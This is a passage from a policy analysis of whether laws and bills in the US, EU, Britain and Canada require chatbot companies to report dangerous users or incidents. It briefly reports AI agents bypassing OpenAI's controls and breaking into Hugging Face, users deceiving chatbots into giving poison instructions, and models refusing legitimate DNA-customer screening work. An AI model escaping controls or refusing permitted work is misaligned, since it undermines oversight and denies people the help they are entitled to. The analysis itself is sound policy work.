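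If the chatbot refused the same user, there would be no failure and so no duty to report. Yet the victim might be in nearly as much danger, since the user could look for the recipe elsewhere. The rule therefore makes little sense as a way to protect victims. It makes more sense as a way to learn about defective models, which is presumably what the sponsors wanted.

The wide trigger would also have brought a small federal office a great many reports, most of them useless. People get chatbots to break their rules all the time, often over something trivial, and each success could count as a failure of a risk-mitigation measure. The sponsors may have removed the trigger for this reason.

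They introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, replaces the trigger for failure of safeguards with "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The threshold is again more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The other triggers are unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, and deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the same list.

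Event D therefore does not apply until someone uses the instructions and hurts more than 50 people. Even then, the company could argue that the model had added nothing, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", and many poison recipes are in books or online. Loss of control does not apply either. The bill does not define the term, but a model that a user has persuaded to answer is still running where its developer put it, and the developer can switch it off.

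Within seven weeks, the sponsors had changed their text so that it no longer covered the Journal's most worrying exchanges, and the Journal published two days later. In other respects the bill is stricter than the draft. It shortens the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and drops the $50 million revenue minimum, so a developer with a very large model and no customers would also have to report. The bill keeps the 24-hour rule, but the rule is much less useful now that it depends on a narrower definition.

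The FRONTIER Act could affect referrals in one indirect way. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If OpenAI promised in its framework to tell the police about users who were trying to build a pathogen weapon, the government could enforce that promise. But the bill does not require OpenAI to make such a promise, and the prospect of fines gives it a reason not to.

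The FRONTIER Act would also replace state rules on incident reporting. This would change little for the users in the Journal's account, because the state rules do not cover them either. However, a state that later wanted to require companies to report dangerous users might face a dispute over whether this counted as incident reporting and was therefore blocked by the Act.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

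Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Its main purpose is to ensure that companies can shut down their systems. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

This bill does mention users, and would require a company to be able to suspend "an account, user, or use pattern" that the company or the secretary of homeland security had identified as a risk. OpenAI could already do this, since it had suspended every account in the Journal's article. The bill would not require OpenAI to report a dangerous user to the secretary, although the secretary could identify one to OpenAI.

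Under a separate reporting duty, a company would have 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about a "covered incident", such as interference with a shutdown instruction or concealment by the system from those monitoring it. Unintended conduct by the system would also count if it caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. This threshold is lower than California's, but Tumbler Ridge would not have met it.

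Event D might just qualify as a "loss-of-control scenario". The examples include a system "behaving contrary to the instruction of such developer or operator" in a high-stakes context. The ricin answer went against OpenAI's instructions, and two people's lives may have been at stake. But the system must also be pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A chatbot deceived by an invented family story is mostly following the user's goal, and the clause seems to be about systems that act on their own. A company would be unlikely to volunteer a report when the reading is this uncertain, even if it risked a penalty of $2 million a day.

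### The seven texts compared

The table gives the main terms of each law and bill. The last column shows whether a developer would have to report event D.

| Law or bill | Who must report | Main triggers | Deadline and recipient | Maximum penalty | Event D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic harm; weight theft or loss of control that injures someone; dangerous deception by the model | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, police or another authority if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
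| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Close to California's | 72 hours, state government | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably not |
| SB 315, Illinois (mostly from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Close to California's | 72 hours, emergency agency and attorney general; 24 hours, police or public safety agency if life is in imminent danger | $3 million per violation | No |
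| Great American AI Act (draft, 2 June 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue | Unauthorized access to weights; failure of risk-mitigation measures; loss of control | 15 days, Center for AI Standards and Innovation; 24 hours, police if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (25 June 2026) | Developers designated by the commerce secretary | Dangerous capabilities or behavior; weight theft; near misses | 7 days, commerce secretary; sooner if serious harm is imminent | $2 million per day | Probably |
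| FRONTIER Act (23 July 2026) | Developers of models above the computing threshold | Catastrophic harm; unauthorized access to weights; loss of control; dangerous deception | 72 hours, Commerce Department; 24 hours, police if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (23 July 2026) | Companies earning $500 million a year from a covered system | Resistance to shutdown; concealment; loss of control; unintended conduct that kills 10 people | 15 days, Department of Homeland Security | $2 million per day | Probably not |

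None of the seven laws and bills requires a company to report Conversation A, B or C if the chatbot refuses. That fits what is known about the users in A and C, who have said nothing about hurting anyone. It is much harder to defend in B, where the user has announced a killing and the company has read the announcement.

If the chatbot answers, A becomes a version of event D, so the company would have to report it under the Great American AI Act draft and perhaps under the AI Incident Reporting Act. If the question is about a common household poison, it is doubtful that the AI Incident Reporting Act would apply, because that bill is about weapons that could endanger the public. The same doubt applies to B if the user wants to kill only one person.

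The virologist in C is the user best able to make a weapon, but could be the one whose conversation is least likely to produce a report. A virologist already has most of the skills that a novice lacks, so the chatbot's answer may provide little "uplift" in the sense of Moran's bill, even though a virologist could do the most with it. And if the company had verified the user and chosen to give a full answer, no safeguard would have failed.

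No law or bill in the table would have required OpenAI to report the hundreds of queries that the Journal described. At most, OpenAI would have had to report that its model had answered some of them. A regulator could have used such a report to demand better safeguards, possibly months before the Journal's article appeared. But the police still would not know who most of the users were.

### What Congress did from August to December 2026

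Another OpenAI failure took up most of the attention lawmakers might have given the poison queries. In July, OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman about the break-in and accused OpenAI of failing to ensure the safety of its products (State Attorneys General, 2026).

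On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), dated 2 September, he complained that neither company's answer was good enough. His follow-up letter to OpenAI asked whether the company had told law enforcement or any government agency about a break-in by its own software, and pointed out that its response named none. The same question would have been worth asking about the users OpenAI had banned.

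Senators from both parties then questioned OpenAI in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Hack*). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate. At the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a model paused until independent oversight exists (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

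The congressional letter closest to the Journal's subject predates the Journal's article and concerns guns. Representative Foushee and colleagues on a House gun violence task force wrote that OpenAI had declined to share Jesse Van Rootselaar's flagged messages with law enforcement. They urged immediate action on the risks that AI systems might be making worse. They identified the problem of a user known to the company but not to the police, whereas the prominent letters to OpenAI between August and December dealt with runaway models.

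One reason may be that a break-in by AI agents was new and had an identifiable corporate victim, while nobody had shown that any of the poison queries led to an injury. Members could also respond to the Hugging Face break-in by promoting bills already in circulation, several of which covered loss of control. They had no comparable bill to promote for unreported users.

A Senate proposal could eventually affect them. Merken and Scarcella describe it as a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand evidence that AI companies were taking precautions against harm. A regulator might one day decide that a reasonable company calls the police about someone in Conversation B. But Merken and Scarcella describe a duty concerning harm caused by the companies' systems, so it might not cover a threat that the chatbot did nothing to assist.

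These proposals had poor prospects in Congress. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported in mid-September that Congress had no agreed approach. Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed that bill still in committee in September. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

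### What OpenAI asked for

On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do, including independent assessments and "clear incident-reporting rules", in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, of overruling the investigators who wanted to call the police. OpenAI denies this.

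Only one of the reporting duties Lehane proposed was specific. If a company's model gets past another organization's security without permission during development or testing, and then reads, changes or destroys protected material, the company should promptly notify that organization in writing. This would have applied to Hugging Face. Lehane added that OpenAI supported federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents" and was still working out which ones to include. Those could include dangerous biology answers. He proposed no duty to report users.

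That omission fits OpenAI's interests, though it doesn't prove that the company opposes such a duty, since the post is about the most capable models and who should oversee them. An incident report can go to a regulator in confidence and need not embarrass any customer. OpenAI now decides alone whether to report a user, and a legal duty would take that decision away. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that, more generally, a company asking for regulation usually has a particular kind in mind. She notes that OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 and later pushed to toughen it.

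A week later OpenAI endorsed three federal bills on biology. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) names them as the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act. A spokesperson said they would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses, but Reuters does not explain how. The first two titles match recommendations that a congressional commission on biotechnology made in 2025, for a shared point of access to biological data and for standards that would make such data usable by AI. Such measures mainly help researchers, though rules on access could also keep the most dangerous data from people who might misuse it. The third bill's contents are harder to infer from its title. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that any of the three would require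 a company to report a user.

OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement that the largest developers hire independent evaluators. Evaluators could discover that a model gives out weapons instructions, which would partly make up for the bill's narrow definition of an incident. But they would examine the company's safeguards, and the bill does not require them to look for dangerous customers.

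In his post, Lehane also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and other protections for young people who use companion chatbots. AB 1864 would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to follow federal screening standards.

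Lehane wrote on Wednesday 9 September that all four bills had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom. Stanciuc reported the next day that Newsom had signed two of them on Tuesday 8 September, but she did not name them. Newsom had until the end of September to decide on the others. As Lehane describes them, none of the four would require a chatbot company to tell the police about a user.

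AB 1864 is the only one of the four that deals directly with biological weapons. It would add a check when someone orders the DNA for a pathogen, a step that a chatbot company cannot see. The check could stop a user whose questions had attracted no attention. It would not stop someone from making ricin, because the toxin comes from castor beans and requires no DNA order.

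## Reporting rules in the European Union, Britain and Canada

OpenAI banned users around the world, and the published accounts do not list their countries. If any of them lived in the European Union, OpenAI may have broken EU law by telling nobody about them. The relevant law has applied since February 2024, but whether OpenAI broke it depends on whether a chatbot "hosts" what its users type, which is unsettled. Canada and Britain had no comparable rule for chatbots, though Canada's Parliament is considering a bill that could lead to one.

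### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online services. Under Article 18, when a hosting service "becomes aware of any information giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. This is a true reporting duty, because fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover.

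Hosting services, such as cloud storage companies and social networks, store information that their users provide, at the users' request. The duty also applies to small companies and to American companies that offer their services to people in the EU.

The duty to report applies only if the service is already aware of the information. The DSA does not require it to search for crimes, and Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor users. But according to the law's preamble, a service can become aware through its own voluntary measures, so a company that chooses to review chats cannot ignore what its reviewers find. If an employee had read the ricin user's messages, OpenAI would almost certainly have counted as aware of them. It is less clear that a classifier's score would be enough if nobody opened the conversation.

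Article 18 applies whether the crime has already happened, is under way or is "likely to take place". It does not mention imminence, so a poisoning planned for next spring counts. OpenAI's own test, an "imminent and credible risk", is narrower, so a company that applied only that test in Europe could miss cases it had to report.

Article 18 still requires a suspected crime, and asking how ricin works is not usually one. Much of this depends on national law. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* that the article "remains open for interpretation" on which national offenses count and what information a company must hand over. The consultation ran from 18 November 2025 to 9 January 2026, according to the Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026). The duty had applied for 21 months when the consultation opened, and the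 Commission was still collecting examples of the crimes it covers.

The report goes to the country concerned, which can be where the crime is expected, where the suspect is or where the victim is. If a student in Lyon threatens an aunt in Madrid, both France and Spain are concerned. A company that cannot identify the country with reasonable certainty must inform the police in the country where it is established, Europol (the EU's police agency), or both. OpenAI's European company is Irish, so if a user had hidden their location, it could still have informed the Irish police or Europol.

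If the American Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, the Act's emergency exception lets OpenAI disclose messages only to American agencies, while Article 18 requires disclosure to European ones. OpenAI might argue that its Irish company holds European users' data and that the Act does not bind that company, or it might rely on another exception. If those arguments failed, OpenAI could face contradictory obligations over the same conversation.

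### Whether ChatGPT is a hosting service

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the law does not mention chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, calls this a first for an AI chatbot.

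The classification does not settle whether Article 18 applies, because the DSA distinguishes search engines from hosting services, and whether a particular search engine also hosts depends on how it works. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search feature, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations involve no web search, which makes ChatGPT what the Commission calls a "hybrid service". They write that it "remains to be seen" whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

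By January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to public security. The Commission will supervise this together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. An assessment could describe poison queries in general terms without identifying anyone. The separate duty in Article 18 binds hosting services of every size, so if the chat function is a hosting service, OpenAI already had that duty when the users in the Journal's investigation wrote their messages.

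OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lends some support to that view. It lists ChatGPT separately from ChatGPT Search among the services it covers, and it describes how the company handles notices under Article 16, which applies only to hosting services. However, the letter also covers a catalog of custom chatbots and a developer forum, which look much more like ordinary hosting, and it does not specify which articles apply to which products. It does not mention Article 18 or give a figure for suspicions reported. According to the letter, OpenAI received no orders from EU governments in 2025 to remove illegal content or provide information under the DSA.

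ChatGPT fits the definition of hosting fairly well when a user types a threat into it, because the text comes from the user and the service normally keeps it in a chat history so that the user can return to it. The case for calling it a host is weaker if the user has set the chat not to be saved. The best argument against calling ChatGPT a host is that users come for answers, which OpenAI's model writes, so storage is incidental and the answers are not information that a user provided. But Article 18 would mostly concern the user's messages.

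National criminal law might also require reporting. Section 138 of Germany's criminal code punishes people who receive credible information about certain planned crimes while they can still be prevented, and fail to report them. These crimes include murder and poisonings that endanger the public. The law applies to individuals, so the employee who read the chat would be at risk, but it is doubtful that Germany could prosecute a reviewer in San Francisco.

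### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A serious incident occurs when an AI system directly or indirectly causes certain kinds of harm, including a death or serious damage to someone's health.

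Under the EU's rules, one death is enough to require a report, a far lower threshold than California's for catastrophic harm. If a user in the EU had murdered their parents with ricin made from ChatGPT's instructions, OpenAI would have had to report the deaths once it knew or reasonably suspected the connection.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, adds deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. The report describes the harm, the events that led to it, the model's part in them and the company's response. It includes near misses only as background to an incident that caused harm.

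The AI Office needs this information to decide whether a model or its safeguards need fixing. It can demand changes or restrict a model's sale, but it cannot question a suspect or search a home. It would also not learn of most dangerous users, because nobody has to file a report until someone gets hurt. Event D, in which a chatbot gives out usable weapons instructions and nobody is injured, is therefore outside the rule. The Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking these obligations only on 2 August 2026, eight days after the Journal's article, so there has been little time to test how broadly "indirectly" can be interpreted.

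### Canadian privacy law

Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, normally requires companies to get a person's consent before disclosing their information. The Conversation's *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported* (2026) quotes an exception for giving information to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. As in the United States, the exception allows a company to disclose the information but does not require it to.

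A company that uses this exception must tell the person in writing, without delay, that it has disclosed their information. That letter could lead someone preparing a poison to destroy the evidence before the police arrive. A separate exception, which avoids this problem, lets a company approach a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past, current or imminent crime.

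When OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, Canadian privacy law gave it at least two possible grounds for telling the police. Neither clearly applied to a user who had described violent scenarios but, as far as is known, had not announced a crime. A foreign company unsure whether either ground applied could easily conclude that doing nothing was safer.

Another bill, C-36, would replace these rules with what the Department of Justice Canada describes as a new law on personal information in commercial activities. The bill's table of contents lists a clause on emergency disclosure among the exceptions to consent, which suggests that disclosure would remain optional.

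### From the Online Harms Act to Bill C-34

Canada had considered a reporting duty well before the shooting. According to the Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), a similar suggestion came up in 2021, when the government was planning an online safety law, but went no further after strong objections. A 2024 bill would have made social media companies explain how they reduced risks to users, but it did not pass before the 2025 election.

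Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* to revive that legislation and include chatbots, but warned against making police reports its main purpose. The government introduced *Bill C-34*, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June (House of Commons of Canada, 2026).

The bill covers chatbots that people can use to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship or therapy, and that have enough users or pose enough risk. It very probably covers ChatGPT but might not cover a specialized tool for virologists, even though that tool's answers could be more dangerous.

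Section 17 is the closest the bill comes to a reporting duty. It would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's and does not require the risk to be imminent. But "should" is advisory, and as the section stands, a company would not break the law merely by ignoring the guidelines.

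Section 52 is less conspicuous but could have more force. If a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or badly hurt someone, it would oblige the company to take whatever measures later regulations prescribe. Regulators could arguably use it to require companies to call the police. The bill doesn't require regulators to do this, and a company would no doubt contest such a broad reading.

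Section 51 of the bill would instead require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. That may help someone in despair or a rage, but someone calmly planning a poisoning could close the window, and section 51 would not require anyone at the company to look at what they wrote.

A social media company that takes down content inciting violence would have to keep it, along with related data, for a year. The chatbot duties also lack an equivalent to this rule, so a banned user's chats might be gone before the police arrived.

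The bill could still reveal how companies use their discretion. Social media companies would have to give the new commission their criteria for notifying police, the number of notifications and the agencies that received them. They could not publish the circumstances of each notification. To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media* also describes a duty for chatbots to be transparent about "crisis-reporting thresholds". The outlet is not a legal authority, but its wording suggests that OpenAI might have to explain a standard that it now describes in a few words.

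None of this is law yet. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left as of 5 December 2026 and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so Marc Miller, the minister responsible, can largely decide which amendments succeed. Much of the debate has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate speech, and section 17 has received little attention.

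The guidelines will take longer, because the commission that must write them does not exist yet. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative member of Parliament who said the government expects to need 12 to 18 months or more to set up the regulator and produce rules or guidance. Even if the bill passes early in 2027, Canadian companies may have no official threshold for calling the RCMP until 2028.

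### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies mainly to search engines and to services where users can encounter each other's content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. ChatGPT's search feature and chatbots that users build and share with others probably fall under the Act. Private conversations with a chatbot that doesn't search the web generally don't, unless the chatbot can produce pornography.

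Services under Britain's Online Safety Act must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including threats to kill. The Act also provides for reports to the National Crime Agency, but only about child sexual exploitation and abuse. It contains no duty to report a threat of murder or a question about poison.

In February 2026 the British government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's illegal-content duties. That would let Ofcom regulate whether a chatbot provides instructions for making ricin. It would not by itself require the chatbot's operator to give the police a user's name, because those duties concern what appears on the service.

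Under section 38B of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, a person who has information that they know or believe might help prevent an act of terrorism must disclose it as soon as reasonably practicable, unless they have a reasonable excuse. Failing to disclose it carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The duty could apply to information about a user who plans to release a pathogen for an ideological cause, but not to information about a family poisoning, which is not terrorism. It would be hard to determine what an American chatbot company "believed" and whether British courts had jurisdiction over it.

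### Conversations A, B and C outside the United States

The table assumes that the user is in the place concerned, that an employee has read the conversation and that nobody has been hurt.

| Law | A: repeated requests for a poison, no purpose given | B: a named victim and a chosen day | C: a self-described virologist with a dual-use question |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DSA, Article 18 | Arguable | Report required if the chatbot is a hosting service | No duty |
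| EU: AI Act | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Canada: current privacy law | No duty; permission to disclose doubtful | No duty, but disclosure permitted | No duty; disclosure probably not permitted |
| Canada: Bill C-34, as introduced | Guidelines might recommend a report | Guidelines would probably recommend a report; chatbot must interrupt the user | No duty |
| Britain: Online Safety Act | No duty | No duty | No duty |
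| Britain: Terrorism Act, section 38B | No duty | Duty only if the plan is terrorism | No duty |

Conversation B in Europe is the only case in the table where a law already in force may require a report, whatever the motive and even if the chosen day is months away. The duty depends on the suspected crime, so it would be the same whether ChatGPT had answered or refused.

A is harder to judge under Article 18. Someone who spends days rewording a request for a poison gives some reason for suspicion, but perhaps only of morbid curiosity. A cautious company might report A anyway to avoid a fine. It would then have to justify disclosing the user's data under EU privacy law, and it could not use Article 18 as the justification without a real suspicion of a crime.

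C gives no grounds for suspicion unless something contradicts the user's story. For example, an employee might discover that the institute the user claims to work for has no virology laboratory. That would be a reason to look further, but lying to a chatbot about a job falls far short of a crime against someone's life.

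## What other mandatory reporting systems show about volume and false alarms

A reporting duty for chatbot companies could send the police so many reports about harmless people that they overlook the dangerous ones. Online services, banks and sellers of certain chemicals already have to report some customers, and their experience gives an idea of how many reports a duty produces and how many prove useful. Companies that make DNA to order, by contrast, check for dangerous customers with almost no legal obligation to do so.

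### Child sexual abuse material

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, requires online services to report child sexual abuse material. The largest companies face fines of up to $1 million for repeatedly and knowingly failing to do so. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, receives the reports through its CyberTipline and makes them available to the police.

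NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of them, and companies sent the rest. Just over 300 companies reported anything, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

According to NCMEC, 18.8 million reports, or 88% of the total, contained enough information for the police to act on. It classed another 4.5 million as informational, because they lacked such details or contained images that companies had already reported many times. The two figures add up to about two million more than the total, and NCMEC does not explain why. If their sum is the correct total, the share of reports that the police could act on falls to 81%.

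Even a figure of 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because "enough information to act on" is an easy standard to meet. NCMEC identified only about 53,000 reports, or 1 in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Its report gives no total for arrests, so readers can't tell from it how often the police found an offender.

False alarms are easier to avoid when reporting child sexual abuse material than they would be when reporting questions about poisons. Possessing the material is a crime, so nobody has to guess what the user intends. Much of it has also circulated before, and software can recognize known files automatically. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. Asking how ricin works, however, is legal, and no database of known files could show which of the people asking intend to use it.

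In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which extended the duty to report to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Reporting these crimes had been voluntary, so the change is close to a test of what happens when reporting becomes compulsory. Enticement reports rose 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose 323%. NCMEC attributes at least part of both increases to the law. Its *Data Insights* cautions that the counts measure only the level of reporting, so they cannot show whether the crimes also became more common.

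More reports did not always give the police more usable information. Amazon AI Services sent over 1.1 million reports in 2025 about suspected abuse material in AI training data. NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that none of the company's reports that year were actionable, according to The Washington Times (2026). The statute lets companies decide most of what a report contains, so a report can be useless to a detective. NCMEC also names two chatbot companies, xAI and Character Technologies, among those whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offense took place. It says that reports from Amazon and xAI improved significantly in early 2026.

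### Suspicious activity reports from banks

An American bank must generally file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction above a set amount involves a crime. Casinos, money transfer firms and some other businesses have similar duties. The reports go to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which keeps them in a database that 464 agencies can search.

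FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), also citing FinCEN, gives 4.1 million for calendar 2025. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the dates alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 700,000. The counts probably include different things. Both sources show the number rising.

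Most of these reports probably never matter to an investigation. According to FinCEN, about 20,000 of the 4.8 million reports, or 0.4%, concerned people under investigation in five FBI programs. The international terrorism program, the closest of the five to a biological weapons case, accounted for 636. These figures understate the reports' value, because many other agencies search the database and a report can become useful years after the bank files it.

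The reports look much more valuable from the investigators' side. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service found at least one report on the main subject in 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. (Both figures include routine reports of large cash transactions.) Bank reports therefore mostly add detail about people investigators had already noticed. A report about a chatbot user would usually be harder to use, because the police would have no existing case to add it to.

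FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 people who use the database, and 86% said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination. The agency cautions that the response rate was low and that it did not check whether those who answered differed from those who didn't.

Banks have good reason to report too much. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, on TD Bank among others. A bank faces no comparable penalty for an unnecessary report, and federal law protects it from lawsuits by the customer. Compliance staff use the term "defensive filings" for reports that a bank files mainly to protect itself.

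### Suspicious purchases of explosives ingredients

Terrorists have made bombs from chemicals that anyone could buy, including those used in the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Manchester in 2017. The European Union restricts sales to the public of the most dangerous of these chemicals, and it requires sellers to report a purchase if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer wants the chemicals for illegal explosives. A seller might have such grounds if the buyer can't explain what the chemicals are for or wants an unusual quantity.

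According to a European Parliament summary, shops and online marketplaces must report a transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious, and may refuse the sale. Reports go to a national contact point that is open day and night. Most of these contact points are in the police or an interior ministry, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). Germany has one for each of its 16 states.

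The Commission's overview does not give the yearly number of reports or the share that proved useful, although the Commission set up a program in 2020 to collect data on the regulation. An earlier Commission review, also summarized by the European Parliament, found that reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts had increased under the previous version of the rules. The review counted this as an improvement in the authorities' ability to investigate. The increase could also mean that shopkeepers had become more nervous, and it is impossible to tell which explanation is right without knowing what the police found.

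A shopkeeper, unlike a chatbot company, knows which substance a buyer wants and how much. The shopkeeper can also ask why before handing it over. But some of the chemicals, such as acetone, are also household products, so the purchase alone reveals little.

### DNA orders

Scientists can assemble some viruses from pieces of synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. Careful companies first compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it matches, they check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. They therefore know what the customer is trying to obtain and whether the customer's employer is real. A chatbot company usually doesn't know either about a self-described virologist like the user in Conversation C.

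There are few legal requirements. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that export rules in over 50 countries make screening necessary for shipments abroad. It adds that in most countries these rules are the main means of enforcement, so a company risks a penalty mostly for sending dangerous sequences to a foreign customer without a license.

Most other screening is voluntary. In July 2026, Acelas, Palya and colleagues found that no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA companies to screen their customers (*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*). The EU is considering such a requirement in its draft Biotech Act, and California's legislature has since passed AB 1864, the DNA screening bill that OpenAI endorsed.

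The United States came closest to a national rule in 2024, when a federal framework directed government-funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but the companies only had to declare that they did so. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the federal health department's preparedness office, still says an update will follow once the revised version is available.

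Voluntary screening of DNA synthesis orders has left large gaps. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without advertising it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (Institute for Progress, 2026) describes several studies in which testers obtained hazardous sequences from companies that screened badly or not at all. In the report's own test, a short fragment of the Ebola genome was delivered to the buyers' shared office, and nobody asked them any questions.

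Very few DNA orders lead to a report to the police. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 companies and other organizations in the field in late 2023. Those that had ever reported an order had done so only once or twice. This could mean that dangerous customers are rare, or that a human check clears up nearly every suspicion. It could also mean that companies don't know how to report, since only seven of the 18 knew they could take a concern to the FBI, and four were certain their own procedures called for it. Federal guidance has recommended such reports since 2010. Kane and Parker contacted 56 organizations and think those that agreed to talk were probably among the most responsible.

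Their study also describes a drawback of lowering the minimum length of DNA that companies screen. Screening shorter pieces can stop a customer from ordering a dangerous gene in fragments, but a short piece is more likely to match many harmless organisms as well, so staff have more false alarms to review.

Reviewing flagged orders is expensive. Acelas and colleagues cite an average customer-checking cost of £0.95 per order, but £73 for an order that the sequence check has flagged. If the two estimates are compatible, about 1 order in 77 needs the full check. In their own test, AI models cut the cost of the initial customer check from $14.04 to $1.18. They had to leave out OpenAI's GPT-5 and one of Anthropic's models, which often refused the work because of biosecurity concerns.

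### The industry letter of June 2026

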